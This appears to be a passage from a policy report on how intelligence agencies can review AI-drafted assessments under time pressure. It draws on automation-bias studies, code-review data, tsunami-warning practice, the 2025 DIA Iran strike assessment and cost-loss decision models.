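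Some of the reviews that disappeared may never have caught much, and the automated reviewer may have caught what people used to find. Reviewers also did not single out AI-written work for lighter review. Requests with an AI label drew about 9 percent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to a merge. The cause looks more like overload, which reduced the review of all work, than misplaced trust in the machine.

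Other studies of programming mostly point the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations, reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of request, including those with no sign of AI. This drop may overstate the loss of attention, since AI tends to produce longer changes and a reviewer may have no more to say about a long one. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 percent of the merged requests people had made with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else.

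Some evidence goes against this picture. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI coding agents drew more comments on average than those from people, yet all five agents' requests merged faster. It suggested that the agents' changes might be narrower and easier to assess. If so, a manager can speed up review without making it worse by giving reviewers smaller things to check.

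Handing some of the reading to AI does not seem to remove the burden. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 percent of the developers it studied used AI to understand requests or guide their review. Those who reviewed with AI still struggled with the volume. The researchers suspected that a heavy load led people to adopt AI review, which would explain why its users were not better off, but their data could not show whether this was true.

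Intelligence agencies would learn even less from a flat rate of corrections. A faulty program often crashes and its users complain, but the 2002 Iraq estimate was proved wrong only after the invasion. If an agency released twice as many assessments and withdrew the same small share, it could not tell from that share whether its reviewers were still doing their job.

### Fluent text and the analyst's judgment

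The aircraft and alien experiments gave people a short recommendation, whereas an analyst using a current language model gets paragraphs. A research note in the CIA's professional journal in June 2026 argued that this changes the problem, because machine-written assessments sound authoritative and analysts may give them too much weight. Analysts with a heavy workload or little time may accept them uncritically. The note also warned that AI influences an analyst before there is a conclusion to check, by framing the question and suggesting which explanations to consider. An analyst who reviews every sentence of a draft could still make an error of omission by missing an explanation that the machine never offered.

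The note is right that framing is harder to check than a claim, though a human draft also frames the issue for its reviewers. The problem could get worse if every agency used the same language model, because their drafts would share its tendencies. But the note makes its argument without experimental evidence, and the evidence from other professions is mixed.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review of research on AI in psychology, cites a randomized trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes research on office work which found that fluent help left people feeling they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. However, the studies reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* did not directly test whether fluent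 text causes more automation bias than a bare recommendation does.

Other trials found little or no copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether a chatbot that helped with referrals from primary care to specialists had influenced doctors' notes. A program trained to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not could do little better than chance. In another trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning about written cases, although the model did well alone, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. The model's fluency did not persuade those physicians, and they evidently failed to benefit from much of what it got right. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones are more often right.

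People will not necessarily check a model's work better when the model improves. Kahn and colleagues cited an earlier review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's claims are wrong and a reviewer catches and corrects 60 percent of the errors. Then 8 percent of the released claims are wrong. If a better model is wrong 5 percent of the time, but the reviewer relaxes and corrects only 30 percent of the errors, 3.5 percent of the released claims are wrong. Readers see fewer errors overall, but each error is more likely to reach them, and they have less reason to expect it.

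### What should hold for intelligence analysts

The safest finding to apply to analysts is that people rely more on machine advice when it is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports this pattern in earlier research, and it fits the explanation based on attention. An analyst can recount the aircraft in a photograph in a minute or two, but testing a claim that a president is bluffing may mean rereading months of reports, which an analyst with an hour left is unlikely to do. Analysts will therefore probably rely on machines most for judgments about intentions, which machines make least reliably.

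It is also reasonable to expect analysts to copy the machine less when they record their own view before seeing its answer, because this step has reduced copying in several kinds of experiment. The step should also slow analysts down, as it did the people in the experiments, and the delay may be longer for analysts. People working alone and without a deadline took about a minute and a half to choose an alien's medicine, while forming a view about a coup can take days.

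The size of the effect is much less certain. Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, while all four that found none used specialists on tasks resembling their jobs. Analysts are specialists whose reputations and careers depend on their work, so the alien puzzles probably exaggerate how much analysts would copy the machine. But the radiologists were specialists too, so this inference may be unreliable.

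As of late 2026, no public experiment seems to have tested working intelligence analysts on machine-written assessments with and without a deadline. It would not be hard to run. An agency could plant errors in a set of drafts and give some analysts a day to review them and others an hour. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the share of errors caught from 60 to 40 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group would need to face about

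(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.2² = 94

planted errors. If each analyst reviewed 12 of them, eight analysts per group would seem to be enough. But one person's answers tend to resemble one another, and if the correlation between them were 0.2, the agency would need about 25 per group. It could recruit another 50 to read the same drafts under a colleague's name, which would show whether analysts treat a machine's prose differently from a person's.

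Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a draft that leaves out an intercept contradicting its main judgment. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, because their participants always received a recommendation before they could change an answer. Those errors may be the more dangerous kind for analysts whose job is to give warning.

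## Which checks can be done before or after release?

Reviewers miss more errors when they hurry, so an agency that wants to release its assessments sooner may do better to do some checks well before the deadline or after release than to rush all of them. When a check can be done depends on whether it needs time, a person who did not help write the draft, or an outcome that isn't known yet.

### What each practice needs

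Only someone who knows a source can check it, and for a human source that means an officer at the agency that runs the source. But a source's record usually changes slowly, so the officer can do much of the work before anyone writes a draft. If every report carried a current note on its source's reliability, drafters would know which reports they could cite freely and which required a call to the officer. If a main judgment depends on a new or doubtful source, the drafter must call before release.

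A second reader, usually a supervisor, should compare a paper's key judgments with the text behind them before release, because many officials will read only the key judgments. For a short paper this takes minutes, and the reader can review the rest after release. In the 2002 Iraq estimate, the key judgments stated as fact what the analysts had only inferred, and such a comparison could have revealed this.

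Agencies asked to concur need to see the draft, and most of the delay comes from waiting for them. They can start earlier by reading sections as the drafter finishes them. They can also finish after the first version is released, as long as it includes a note that other agencies have not agreed to it.

An agency can dissent only once there is a judgment to oppose, and its dissent is mainly useful if it reaches the president before he acts. Writing a dissent takes little time, but an urgent paper may go out before an agency has read enough to know that it disagrees. In that case, the paper should name the agencies that have not read it, and the next version can include any late dissent.

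The drafter can assign a confidence level in minutes. Readers need it while they are deciding, so it has to be in the assessment at release. It matters more when the agencies have skipped other checks, because readers then have little else to help them judge the assessment.

Alternative analysis needs people who do not share the drafter's assumptions, and it is more useful the earlier it starts. A team that begins once the draft is finished mostly argues about wording. An agency can commission the work on a lasting subject, such as a rival's weapons program, months before anyone asks for an estimate. It could have done so for Iraq, where the main assumption was more than ten years old. Software can list other explanations in seconds, but *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), the June note in the CIA's journal, warned that generative models produce many convincing hypotheses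 that are wrong. An analyst has to spend time ruling each one out.

Review by outside experts is the easiest check to schedule before or after release, because the experts are independent either way. They can criticize a method before an agency adopts it, or read a selection of released papers every few months.

Scoring has to wait until the outcome is known, but the drafter must prepare for it at release by stating a probability and a date by which the answer should be clear. A forecast that says only that something "could" happen can't be scored.

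### Approving a method in advance

Under standing approval, officials check a whole class of products before any are made, by testing the system on past cases instead of reading each item. NGA, the imagery agency, apparently gives this approval to some of its products.

The number of past cases limits what officials can approve this way. Suppose that a system is wrong on a share p of items. The chance that n randomly chosen test items contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If the testers find no errors, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p that makes this chance less than 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest error rate they cannot rule out is about

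p = 3/n.

Three hundred test items without an error therefore support a claim that the system is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, and 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1 percent. An agency can find 3,000 old photographs of airfields with known aircraft counts, but it cannot find 300 threatened invasions. Standing approval therefore suits counting and detection far better than judgments about what a leader will do.

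The test also covers only material like the test items. If an adversary starts using inflatable decoys or the supplier updates the model, the error rate can rise without anyone noticing. An approval should therefore specify the kinds of claim and the conditions it covers, and lapse whenever the software changes. It should also have an expiry date, because officials can easily put off ending an approval but would at least have to look at the record to renew one.

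CIA director John Ratcliffe has argued that the agency cannot wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). He is right that no test will bring the error rate to zero, but officials can still decide how much risk to accept for each kind of product. They can correct course only if somebody is looking for the errors.

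A broader case for relying on machines starts from the idea that intelligence has always involved delegation. *AI and expertise*, an article in the September 2026 issue of the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, described intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. Policymakers cannot attend another country's deliberations and lack the capacity to process what the agencies collect. If a president already relies on work he cannot repeat, an analyst who relies on software might seem to be doing nothing new. Schlickenmaier's *Software-Defined Intelligence*, in the same issue, warned that without radical change the agencies could become obsolete before they know it.

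An analyst's delegation to a program is only partly like a president's delegation to agencies. A president can question the people to whom he delegates, hear from agencies that disagree with them, and dismiss their director. An analyst can stop using a program, but the program can't be held accountable, and the analyst must still answer for its work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation as a series of decisions that include transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as the task. An agency that lets software release items has transferred some authority, but a named official has to remain accountable. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, took a similar view in GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, asking who takes on the risk and makes the decisions when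 AI does the processing.

The analyst has an advantage over the president because he can usually read the same reports as the software. He delegates to save time, not because he lacks access, so he can check a claim whenever it matters enough.

Defenders of delegation could correctly answer that the agencies have never met the 3/n standard either, since nobody has tested their judgment on 300 invasions. It would be unfair to demand perfection from software alone. But different agencies can make different mistakes and argue about them. If they all relied on one system, its mistakes would show up in every agency's analysis. There would be much less reason to insist on a signature for each product if a system built up a scored record on real intelligence questions, like the one the Canadian analysts have.

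### What the official rules require

Directive 203 applies to finished intelligence whether a person or a machine drafts it. Its legal basis is a duty that the 2004 intelligence reform law gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), according to a Belfer Center (2024) report on AI and analytic tradecraft. The Director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, an official summary. An amendment to ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires agency heads to make sure analysts receive annual training in the standards.

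Rules that mention AI are more scattered. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* tells each agency to appoint a chief AI officer but leaves bias in analysis to Directive 203. ICD 505 cites an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so its present force is uncertain. The most concrete public rule, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, covers only open-source work. According to Pangea Research, it dates from 2017, took its present form in 2024, and explains how analysts should document their use of an AI tool. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes the standard.

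A framework that the Biden administration issued with its October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output unless a warning told the reader so. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that replaced the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, apparently including the warning rule, according to Edwards (2026) in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The new memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders new policy on how national security agencies govern AI, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. As of October 2026, no replacement for the warning rule seems to be public, so a label such as NGA's is probably the agency's own choice.

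A lack of clear rules does not necessarily speed agencies up. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), written with an Australian research institute, found that unclear legal and policy guidance, along with doubts about the technology's value, had led some managers to ban generative AI or severely limit its use. The CIA has tried to fill the gap. One of its deputy directors told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that the agency was writing AI tradecraft and comparing it with its existing tradecraft.

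A useful minimum would be to state who checked a product and whether a machine wrote it, since readers learn little from the label "AI-assisted" alone.

### Checks that run while the analyst writes

Software can check a draft's form each time the author saves it. Directive 206 sets out how sources must appear in the analytic products that each agency designates, as Pangea Research's *Show Your Work* explained. A program can confirm that every factual claim has a citation, that the cited report exists, and that the draft's numbers match the report's. It can also flag a sentence that combines a likelihood with a confidence level, which Directive 203 forbids. Because the author fixes these faults while drafting, the supervisor does not have to look for them on the last day.

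None of this shows that the cited report is true or that the draft includes everything important. ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* says that when an analyst pastes a report's text into an AI system, the caveats attached to the report may be left out, and only the analyst knows what is missing. Suitor, whose company sells AI to intelligence agencies, proposed that a record stay with the paper at every handoff. It would include the original question, the sources and their limits, the earlier judgments, and the AI suggestions that people accepted or rejected. He has a commercial interest in this, but the proposal is sensible because a reviewer could see what the analyst discarded.

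An AI reviewer can go further and question the reasoning, but the early results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested language models on 83 published scientific papers containing 91 known errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21 percent of them, and only about 6 percent of the faults it reported matched a known error. At that rate, a person would have to examine about 16 reported faults to find one confirmed error, although a few of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded. Newer models are much better at related tasks, so these figures are probably out of date.

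A more modest use of AI worked better. Before the 2025 meeting of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, the organizers randomly selected peer reviewers to receive AI feedback on their draft reviews. Thakkar and colleagues (2025) reported that 27 percent of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The software mainly pointed out vague or unsupported comments, and the reviewers decided what to change.

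Even a capable AI reviewer may share the author's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Suppose that an AI system drafts a claim that is wrong, and a second system answers the same question without seeing the draft. If the second system's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it might be wrong 20 percent of the time and spread its mistakes evenly over three wrong answers. It would then repeat the drafter's mistake in 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 7 percent, of such cases. But questions that mislead one model tend to mislead others. If the second system is wrong on half of the questions the first got wrong, and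 gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, it repeats the mistake in

0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent

of cases. The two systems would still disagree on 70 percent of the drafter's errors, which is a good return on a few seconds of computing. But a supervisor should not count a machine's agreement as if it were another agency's. As with agencies, the check is worth more if the second system can search reporting that the first did not have.

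### Counting silence as consent

Agencies could also shorten coordination by setting a deadline and treating an agency that does not reply as agreeing. NATO can adopt texts this way. In March 2020, when the pandemic kept the United Nations General Assembly from meeting, the Assembly allowed resolutions to pass this way if members had at least 72 hours to object.

A deadline saves time because the slowest agency usually determines how long coordination takes. Suppose that six agencies each take a day on average to read a draft, with reading times that vary at random in the same way as the review times in the simple queue model. The first reply then comes after an average of 1/6 of a day, the next after another 1/5, and so on. Waiting for all six takes

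1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.45 days.

With a one-day deadline, each of the six agencies has a 63 percent chance of finishing its review of the draft, so on average nearly four will finish.

The cost is that silence may hide an objection. Suppose that each agency has a 10 percent chance of disagreeing with the draft, and that any agency that reads it and disagrees will say so. After one day, 37 percent of agencies have not read it. The chance that a silent agency would have objected is

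(0.1 × 0.37) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) = 3.9 percent.

That is small for a single agency, but if all six are silent, there is about a 21 percent chance that at least one would have objected. A two-day deadline reduces this to about 9 percent, but it saves less than half a day on average.

The rule would also weaken the smaller agencies most. The State Department's intelligence bureau has far fewer analysts than the CIA and would probably miss more deadlines, yet it called the Iraqi uranium claim "highly dubious" in 2002. Uneven automation could make this worse. War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer*, by a former Pentagon and intelligence staff officer, warned that staff teams that depend on one another will stop keeping pace with each other if some automate much more than others. An agency that drafts with AI could send out papers faster than an agency without it can read them.

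The paper could remove much of the danger by listing which agencies agreed, which objected and which did not reply, so that readers would not mistake silence for support. On the most serious subjects, an agency that needs more time could also be allowed to pause the deadline, but it would have to explain the delay to the Director.

### Alerts that go out first

Earthquake and tsunami agencies routinely release a warning before they know how severe the event is, and then correct it. On 11 March 2011, Japan's meteorological agency issued a public earthquake warning less than nine seconds after an instrument first detected the shock, and a tsunami warning three minutes after the earthquake began.

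| Event | First tsunami alert | Correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 11 March 2011 | After 3 minutes, waves of 3 to 6 meters on the worst-hit coasts | After 28 minutes, 6 to 10 meters, and later more | Waves well above 10 meters in places |
| Northern California, 5 December 2024 | After about 5 minutes, for nearly five million people | Canceled after about 70 minutes | No damaging wave |
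| Japan, after the Russian earthquake of 30 July 2025 | After 12 minutes, waves of up to 1 meter | After 75 minutes, up to 3 meters | Highest wave about 1.4 meters |

In 2011 the agency first estimated a magnitude of 7.9, but the true magnitude was 9.0, so the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as the estimate implied. The correction came while many people could still have moved to higher ground, but some of them did not receive it because of power cuts. Others had heard a forecast of a three-meter tsunami and thought they were safe because they lived behind a higher sea wall.

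Since 2013, the agency's first warning after an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more has used words such as "huge" instead of a height in meters. The agency adds the numbers once instrument data can support them. This lets it warn people just as quickly, without the figure that misled people.

These systems tolerate many false alarms. By one widely cited count, about three quarters of the tsunami warnings for Hawaii between 1949 and the late 1990s were unnecessary, and a single evacuation in 1986 cost roughly $30 million. The United States then installed pressure sensors on the ocean floor. In November 2003 one of them showed that a wave from the Aleutian Islands was tiny, and forecasters canceled the warning before Hawaii had to evacuate. Checking the warning quickly after issuing it did more good here than delaying it would have.

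Earthquake alerts have also been inaccurate. In the Japanese fiscal year that ended in March 2011, only 28 percent of the shaking forecasts came within one level of the measured intensity, largely because overlapping aftershocks caused errors. Two years later, after changes to the software, the figure was 79 percent. In December 2025 the American system issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. People still accept such alerts, probably because taking cover requires little time or effort.

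A tide gauge shows within hours whether a tsunami warning was right. Intelligence warnings usually take longer to check, so they are corrected more slowly. Politicians may also have staked their reputations on an intelligence warning, which affects how people treat a revision.

### The first report on the Iran strikes

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Hours later, President Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program, before the intelligence agencies had released any formal assessment, as a Just Security article pointed out. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued its first damage assessment on 23 June. It found that the strikes had set the program back by only a few months, according to people who described it to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) of the Associated Press. Good Morning America (2025) reported that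 U.S. Central Command had helped produce the assessment and that officials expected the findings to change as more evidence came in. The assessment was based mainly on satellite images, according to Deseret News (2025).

An official who had read the assessment told ABC News (2025) that a disclaimer at the top said a full assessment would need "days to weeks" of data. The disclaimer also stated, "This product has not been coordinated with the intelligence community." The CIA, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department had yet to contribute. A senior DIA official called the document a "preliminary, low confidence assessment." These were the right warnings for a paper that, according to another Just Security article, the agency had produced within 24 hours of the strike.

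CNN revealed the findings on 24 June, and "a few months" became the headline. The paper's labels became public later, and officials used them to dispute its conclusions. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, pointed out that it was "low confidence," though Fox News noted that the term is common for initial assessments. Ratcliffe and Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, issued statements citing new intelligence of more severe damage. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman put the setback at one to two years. In August Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon gave no detailed public reason, so any link to the assessment is an inference.

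Because the evidence was so thin, the true damage could have been greater or smaller than the DIA judged, and the label did not support the claim that the program had been destroyed. Hegseth could fairly say that the finding might be wrong, but the same caution applied at least as strongly to the president's earlier statement, which had no published assessment behind it.

The DIA was justified in not waiting, because commanders and the president may have needed to know within days whether to strike again, and the labels gave authorized readers the information they needed. The trouble began when the secret paper, which the other agencies had not agreed to, became public. Coordination would not have prevented the leak, but a judgment shared by several agencies would have been harder to dismiss.

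Different wording might have been harder to distort after the leak. Officials could separate "low confidence" from "a few months" because the estimate and the caveat were separate statements. The drafters could have written that one day of satellite images could not show whether the delay was months or years. That would have been less useful to a commander who wanted a best guess, but it would have given reporters no number to repeat. Similarly, Japan's first tsunami warnings after the largest earthquakes now leave out the wave height.

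Officials also issued the later corrections as public statements, each with its own claims. Outsiders could not see which evidence had changed or whether the DIA's analysts agreed with the new conclusion.

### Revisions, recalls and scores

An agency that releases a paper before finishing its checks needs a regular way to revise it. Each version can carry a number and a sentence on what has changed and why. Directive 203 already requires that explanation when a judgment differs from an earlier one. The agency should send each new version to everyone who received the previous one. If the judgment has not changed, the notice can be one line long.

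Earlier versions of a paper should remain readable. Practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief proposed replacing the intelligence cycle and recording where each piece of information came from, which system action brought it up, and what the analysts decided about it. If a judgment proved wrong, an agency could then trace the mistake to a particular source or to the weight an analyst had given it, and find every other paper that relied on the same source.

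Recall notices have failed in the past for lack of such a record. In May 2002 the DIA warned other agencies that a defector who had described Iraqi mobile biological weapons facilities was a fabricator. The presidential commission on Iraq found that his information still appeared in the October 2002 estimate and in Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations the following February. The people using his reports had not connected them to the warning. The CIA did not recall the reporting of another source, Curveball, until May 2004, fourteen months after the invasion.

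A recall therefore has to cover the papers that relied on a source as well as notify the people who read them. If five assessments cite a source and four later papers cite each of those, 25 papers may need correction, and no reader will remember them all. Software that stores citations can find the papers in seconds, flag them and notify every recipient. Analysts would still have to decide whether each judgment holds without the source, starting with the papers that leaders are using.

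An agency can do the scoring on a slower schedule, by comparing each recorded probability with the outcome and having people audit a random sample of products released without individual review. It should use the results to decide whether to renew a standing approval and to assess whether AI reviewers caught anything that people would have missed.

The table shows how far each practice can move when time is short.

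| Practice | What it needs | Where most of the work can go | What should stay at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source check | The collecting agency's knowledge | Before, in reliability notes. Alongside, in automated citation checks. After, in recall notices | A call about any new or doubtful source behind a main judgment |
| Second reader | A fresh eye and some time | Before, through standing approval of routine products. Alongside, with AI reviewers. After, for supporting text | A comparison of the key judgments with the text behind them |
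| Agency concurrence | Time to read, and evidence the drafter lacks | Alongside, by a fixed deadline. After, for a first version | A list of agencies that agreed, objected or did not reply |
| Dissent | A judgment to oppose | After, in a numbered revision, if an agency reads the paper late | Every objection already known |
| Confidence level | A few minutes' thought about the evidence | Nowhere else | All of it, in the same sentence as any figure likely to travel alone |
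| Alternative analysis | People with different assumptions | Before, on lasting subjects. Alongside, on new ones | The strongest competing explanation |
| Outside experts | Independence and access | Before, on methods. After, on selected papers | Usually nothing |
| Later scoring | A known outcome | After | A probability and a date for checking it |

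## When is it worth waiting for review?

Agencies can do many of their checks before a crisis or after release. But an official who receives an unreviewed warning may still have to choose between acting on it and waiting to hear whether other agencies agree. Meteorologists have studied a similar choice since the 1920s using a simple calculation called the cost-loss model, which can also account for the chance that a review finishes too late.

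### The basic rule

Suppose that an attack is coming with probability p. Alerting the armed forces costs C whether or not the attack comes, and being unprepared for an attack costs L. Doing nothing therefore costs pL on average, so an official should alert the forces if

pL > C, or p > C/L.

*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) illustrates the rule with an outdoor event. The organizer should cancel if the chance of bad weather is greater than the cost of cancelling divided by the loss from bad weather on the day.

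Suppose the chance of an attack is 30 percent (p = 0.3), an alert costs 10 (C), and the alert would prevent a loss of 50 (L). Doing nothing costs 15 on average and alerting costs 10, so the official should alert. Alerting is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent. Seven in ten alerts at a 30 percent risk will be false, so a false alert does not show that the official decided badly. By the same rule, Charles Allen's 1990 estimate of a 60 percent chance of Iraqi action against Kuwait justified any precaution that cost less than 60 percent of the loss it would prevent.

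### A review that may finish too late

Now suppose that other agencies can review the warning first. Let q be the probability that an attack, if one is coming, begins before the review ends. A perfect review clears every false warning at no cost, and the official alerts the forces only if the attack is real. Waiting then costs

0.3 × [(1 − q) × 10 + q × 50] = 3 + 12q.

This is less than 10, the cost of alerting at once, if q is below 0.58.

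Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose that they miss 10 percent of real attacks and pass 20 percent of false warnings. When an attack is coming and the review ends in time, the average cost is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14. False warnings that pass the review add 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.4. Waiting costs

0.3 × [(1 − q) × 14 + q × 50] + 1.4 = 5.6 + 10.8q,

and it pays only if q is below 0.41. An official should wait less time for a poorer review.

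The limit also depends on how likely the attack seemed to begin with.

| Probability of attack | Wait for a perfect review if q is below | Wait for the poorer review if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 30 percent | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 70 percent | 0.11 | Never wait |

At 70 percent, a warning that failed the poorer review would still leave a 23 percent chance of attack, which is above the 20 percent threshold. The official should alert the forces whatever the reviewers conclude, so there is no reason to wait for them.

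To turn q into days, suppose that an attack, if it is coming, is equally likely to begin at any time in the next ten days. At a 30 percent risk, the perfect review is worth waiting for if it takes less than 5.8 days, and the poorer one if it takes less than 4.1. The average loss is 6.7 with a poorer review that takes one day. With a perfect review that takes six days, it is 10.2, which is worse than not waiting at all. On these numbers, a quick check by two well-placed agencies would be better than full coordination that takes most of a week.

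### What the calculation assumes

The numbers are invented, and the calculation depends on several assumptions. An attack either happens or does not. An alert takes effect immediately, prevents the whole loss and costs the same whether or not the attack happens. The official can measure all costs and losses on one scale and wants the lowest average cost. The estimated probability of attack is accurate and changes only when the review ends. The review costs nothing, the official follows its conclusion, and an attack that begins before it ends causes the full loss. The adversary does not react to the alert or the delay, and a false alarm does not affect how people treat the next warning.

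Some of these assumptions are unrealistic. Alerts take time to work, so if reserves need two days to reach the front, a review that ends one day before the attack is too late.

A precaution may also become more expensive while the official waits. Jewson and colleagues model this problem with an event organizer who would pay less to cancel on Thursday than on Friday but would have a better forecast on Friday. Suppose flying an embassy's staff out costs 10 today and 20 next week, and an attack while they are still there would cause a loss of 50. The official sees a 40 percent chance that next week's evidence will call for an evacuation. If it does not, there will still be a 5 percent chance of attack. The expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 50 = 9.5, slightly less than the cost of leaving today. If next week's flights cost 25, waiting would cost 11.5, more than leaving today.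 Jewson and colleagues tested their rule on real temperature forecasts and found that it generally led to better decisions than simpler strategies, though not in every setting.

Leaders may also care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about the average loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example of daily warnings about a hazard that occurs about once a month. The average loss was lowest when the system gave false alarms on 8 percent of quiet days, but the risk of a very large total loss was lowest at 23 percent. A leader who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe should therefore tolerate more false alarms, and wait less, than the basic rule suggests.

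Stephenson's formulas also show how good a warning system must be before officials can act on its alarms without any review. Acting on every alarm is better than never acting only if

H/F > [C/(L − C)] × [(1 − s)/s],

where s is the chance of an attack on any given day, H is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, and F is the share of quiet days that do. With the same costs as before and a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each day, H must be about 250 times F. A system that detects 90 percent of attacks can then afford a false alarm on only about 0.36 percent of quiet days, or between one and two a year. If people with the poorer reviewers' error rates check each alarm in time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the system can afford about six a year. An agency with a noisy automated system therefore gains a lot from even a mediocre review, provided it is quick.

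### Precautions that officials can undo

The basic rule charges the same price for a precaution whether or not the attack comes. In practice, officials can cancel some steps cheaply when a warning proves false, while others do lasting damage. Let K be the cost of acting when no attack is coming. Acting at once costs pC + (1 − p)K, and waiting for a perfect review costs pC + pq(L − C). The pC terms cancel, so waiting pays if

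q < (1 − p)K ÷ [p(L − C)].

In the table, each step costs 10 if the attack is real and prevents the whole loss, so only K differs.

| Step | K | Wait at a 30 percent risk if q is below | Wait at a 90 percent risk if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert that officials can cancel | 4 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| An ordinary alert | 10 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| A strike on the adversary before he attacks | 200 | Always wait | 0.56 |

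Officials should hardly ever delay a small, reversible precaution for review. They may be right to delay an irreversible step even when an attack is 90 percent likely, because a 10 percent chance of starting a needless war is such a serious risk.

Taking a small precaution at once also gives reviewers more time. Suppose that moving a brigade forward costs 1 and would cut the loss from a surprise attack from 50 to 35. If the official moves the brigade and then waits for the perfect review, the cost is

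1 + 0.3 × [(1 − q) × 10 + q × 35] = 4 + 7.5q.

That is less than the cost of a full alert as long as q is below 0.8, instead of 0.58.

On 25 September 1973, King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria was ready to attack, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, an account of the intelligence failure before that October's war. Israel's military intelligence chiefs dismissed the warning as vague. Defense Minister Moshe Dayan also doubted that war was coming, but he visited the Golan Heights the next day and ordered an armored brigade there. The brigade doubled Israel's tanks on the Golan to 177, against 1,400 Syrian tanks when the war began. *Enigma* credits the move with preventing defeat on that front.

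On 5 October the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert, although the head of military intelligence thought war extremely unlikely. The next morning Elazar proposed a pre-emptive air strike, but Meir and Dayan refused because of the diplomatic risk, according to *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, an article from the Israeli research institute INSS. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. More review would not have changed the decision on the strike, because striking first would have harmed Israel diplomatically even if the attack was certain. The alert was a sensible precaution, but it was not enough. INSS concluded that Elazar and Dayan had underestimated the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold until the reserves arrived. Leaders who have taken an easy precaution can overestimate how much it protects them.

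### What false alarms do to later belief

The basic rule also treats each alert in isolation. If people stop responding after false alarms, each false alarm does more harm than the rule counts. Suppose the lost trust adds 5 to K in the formula above, raising it from 10 to 15. At a 30 percent risk, the perfect review is then worth waiting for up to q = 0.88. Whether agencies should wait that much longer depends on how much false alarms reduce people's response to later alerts.

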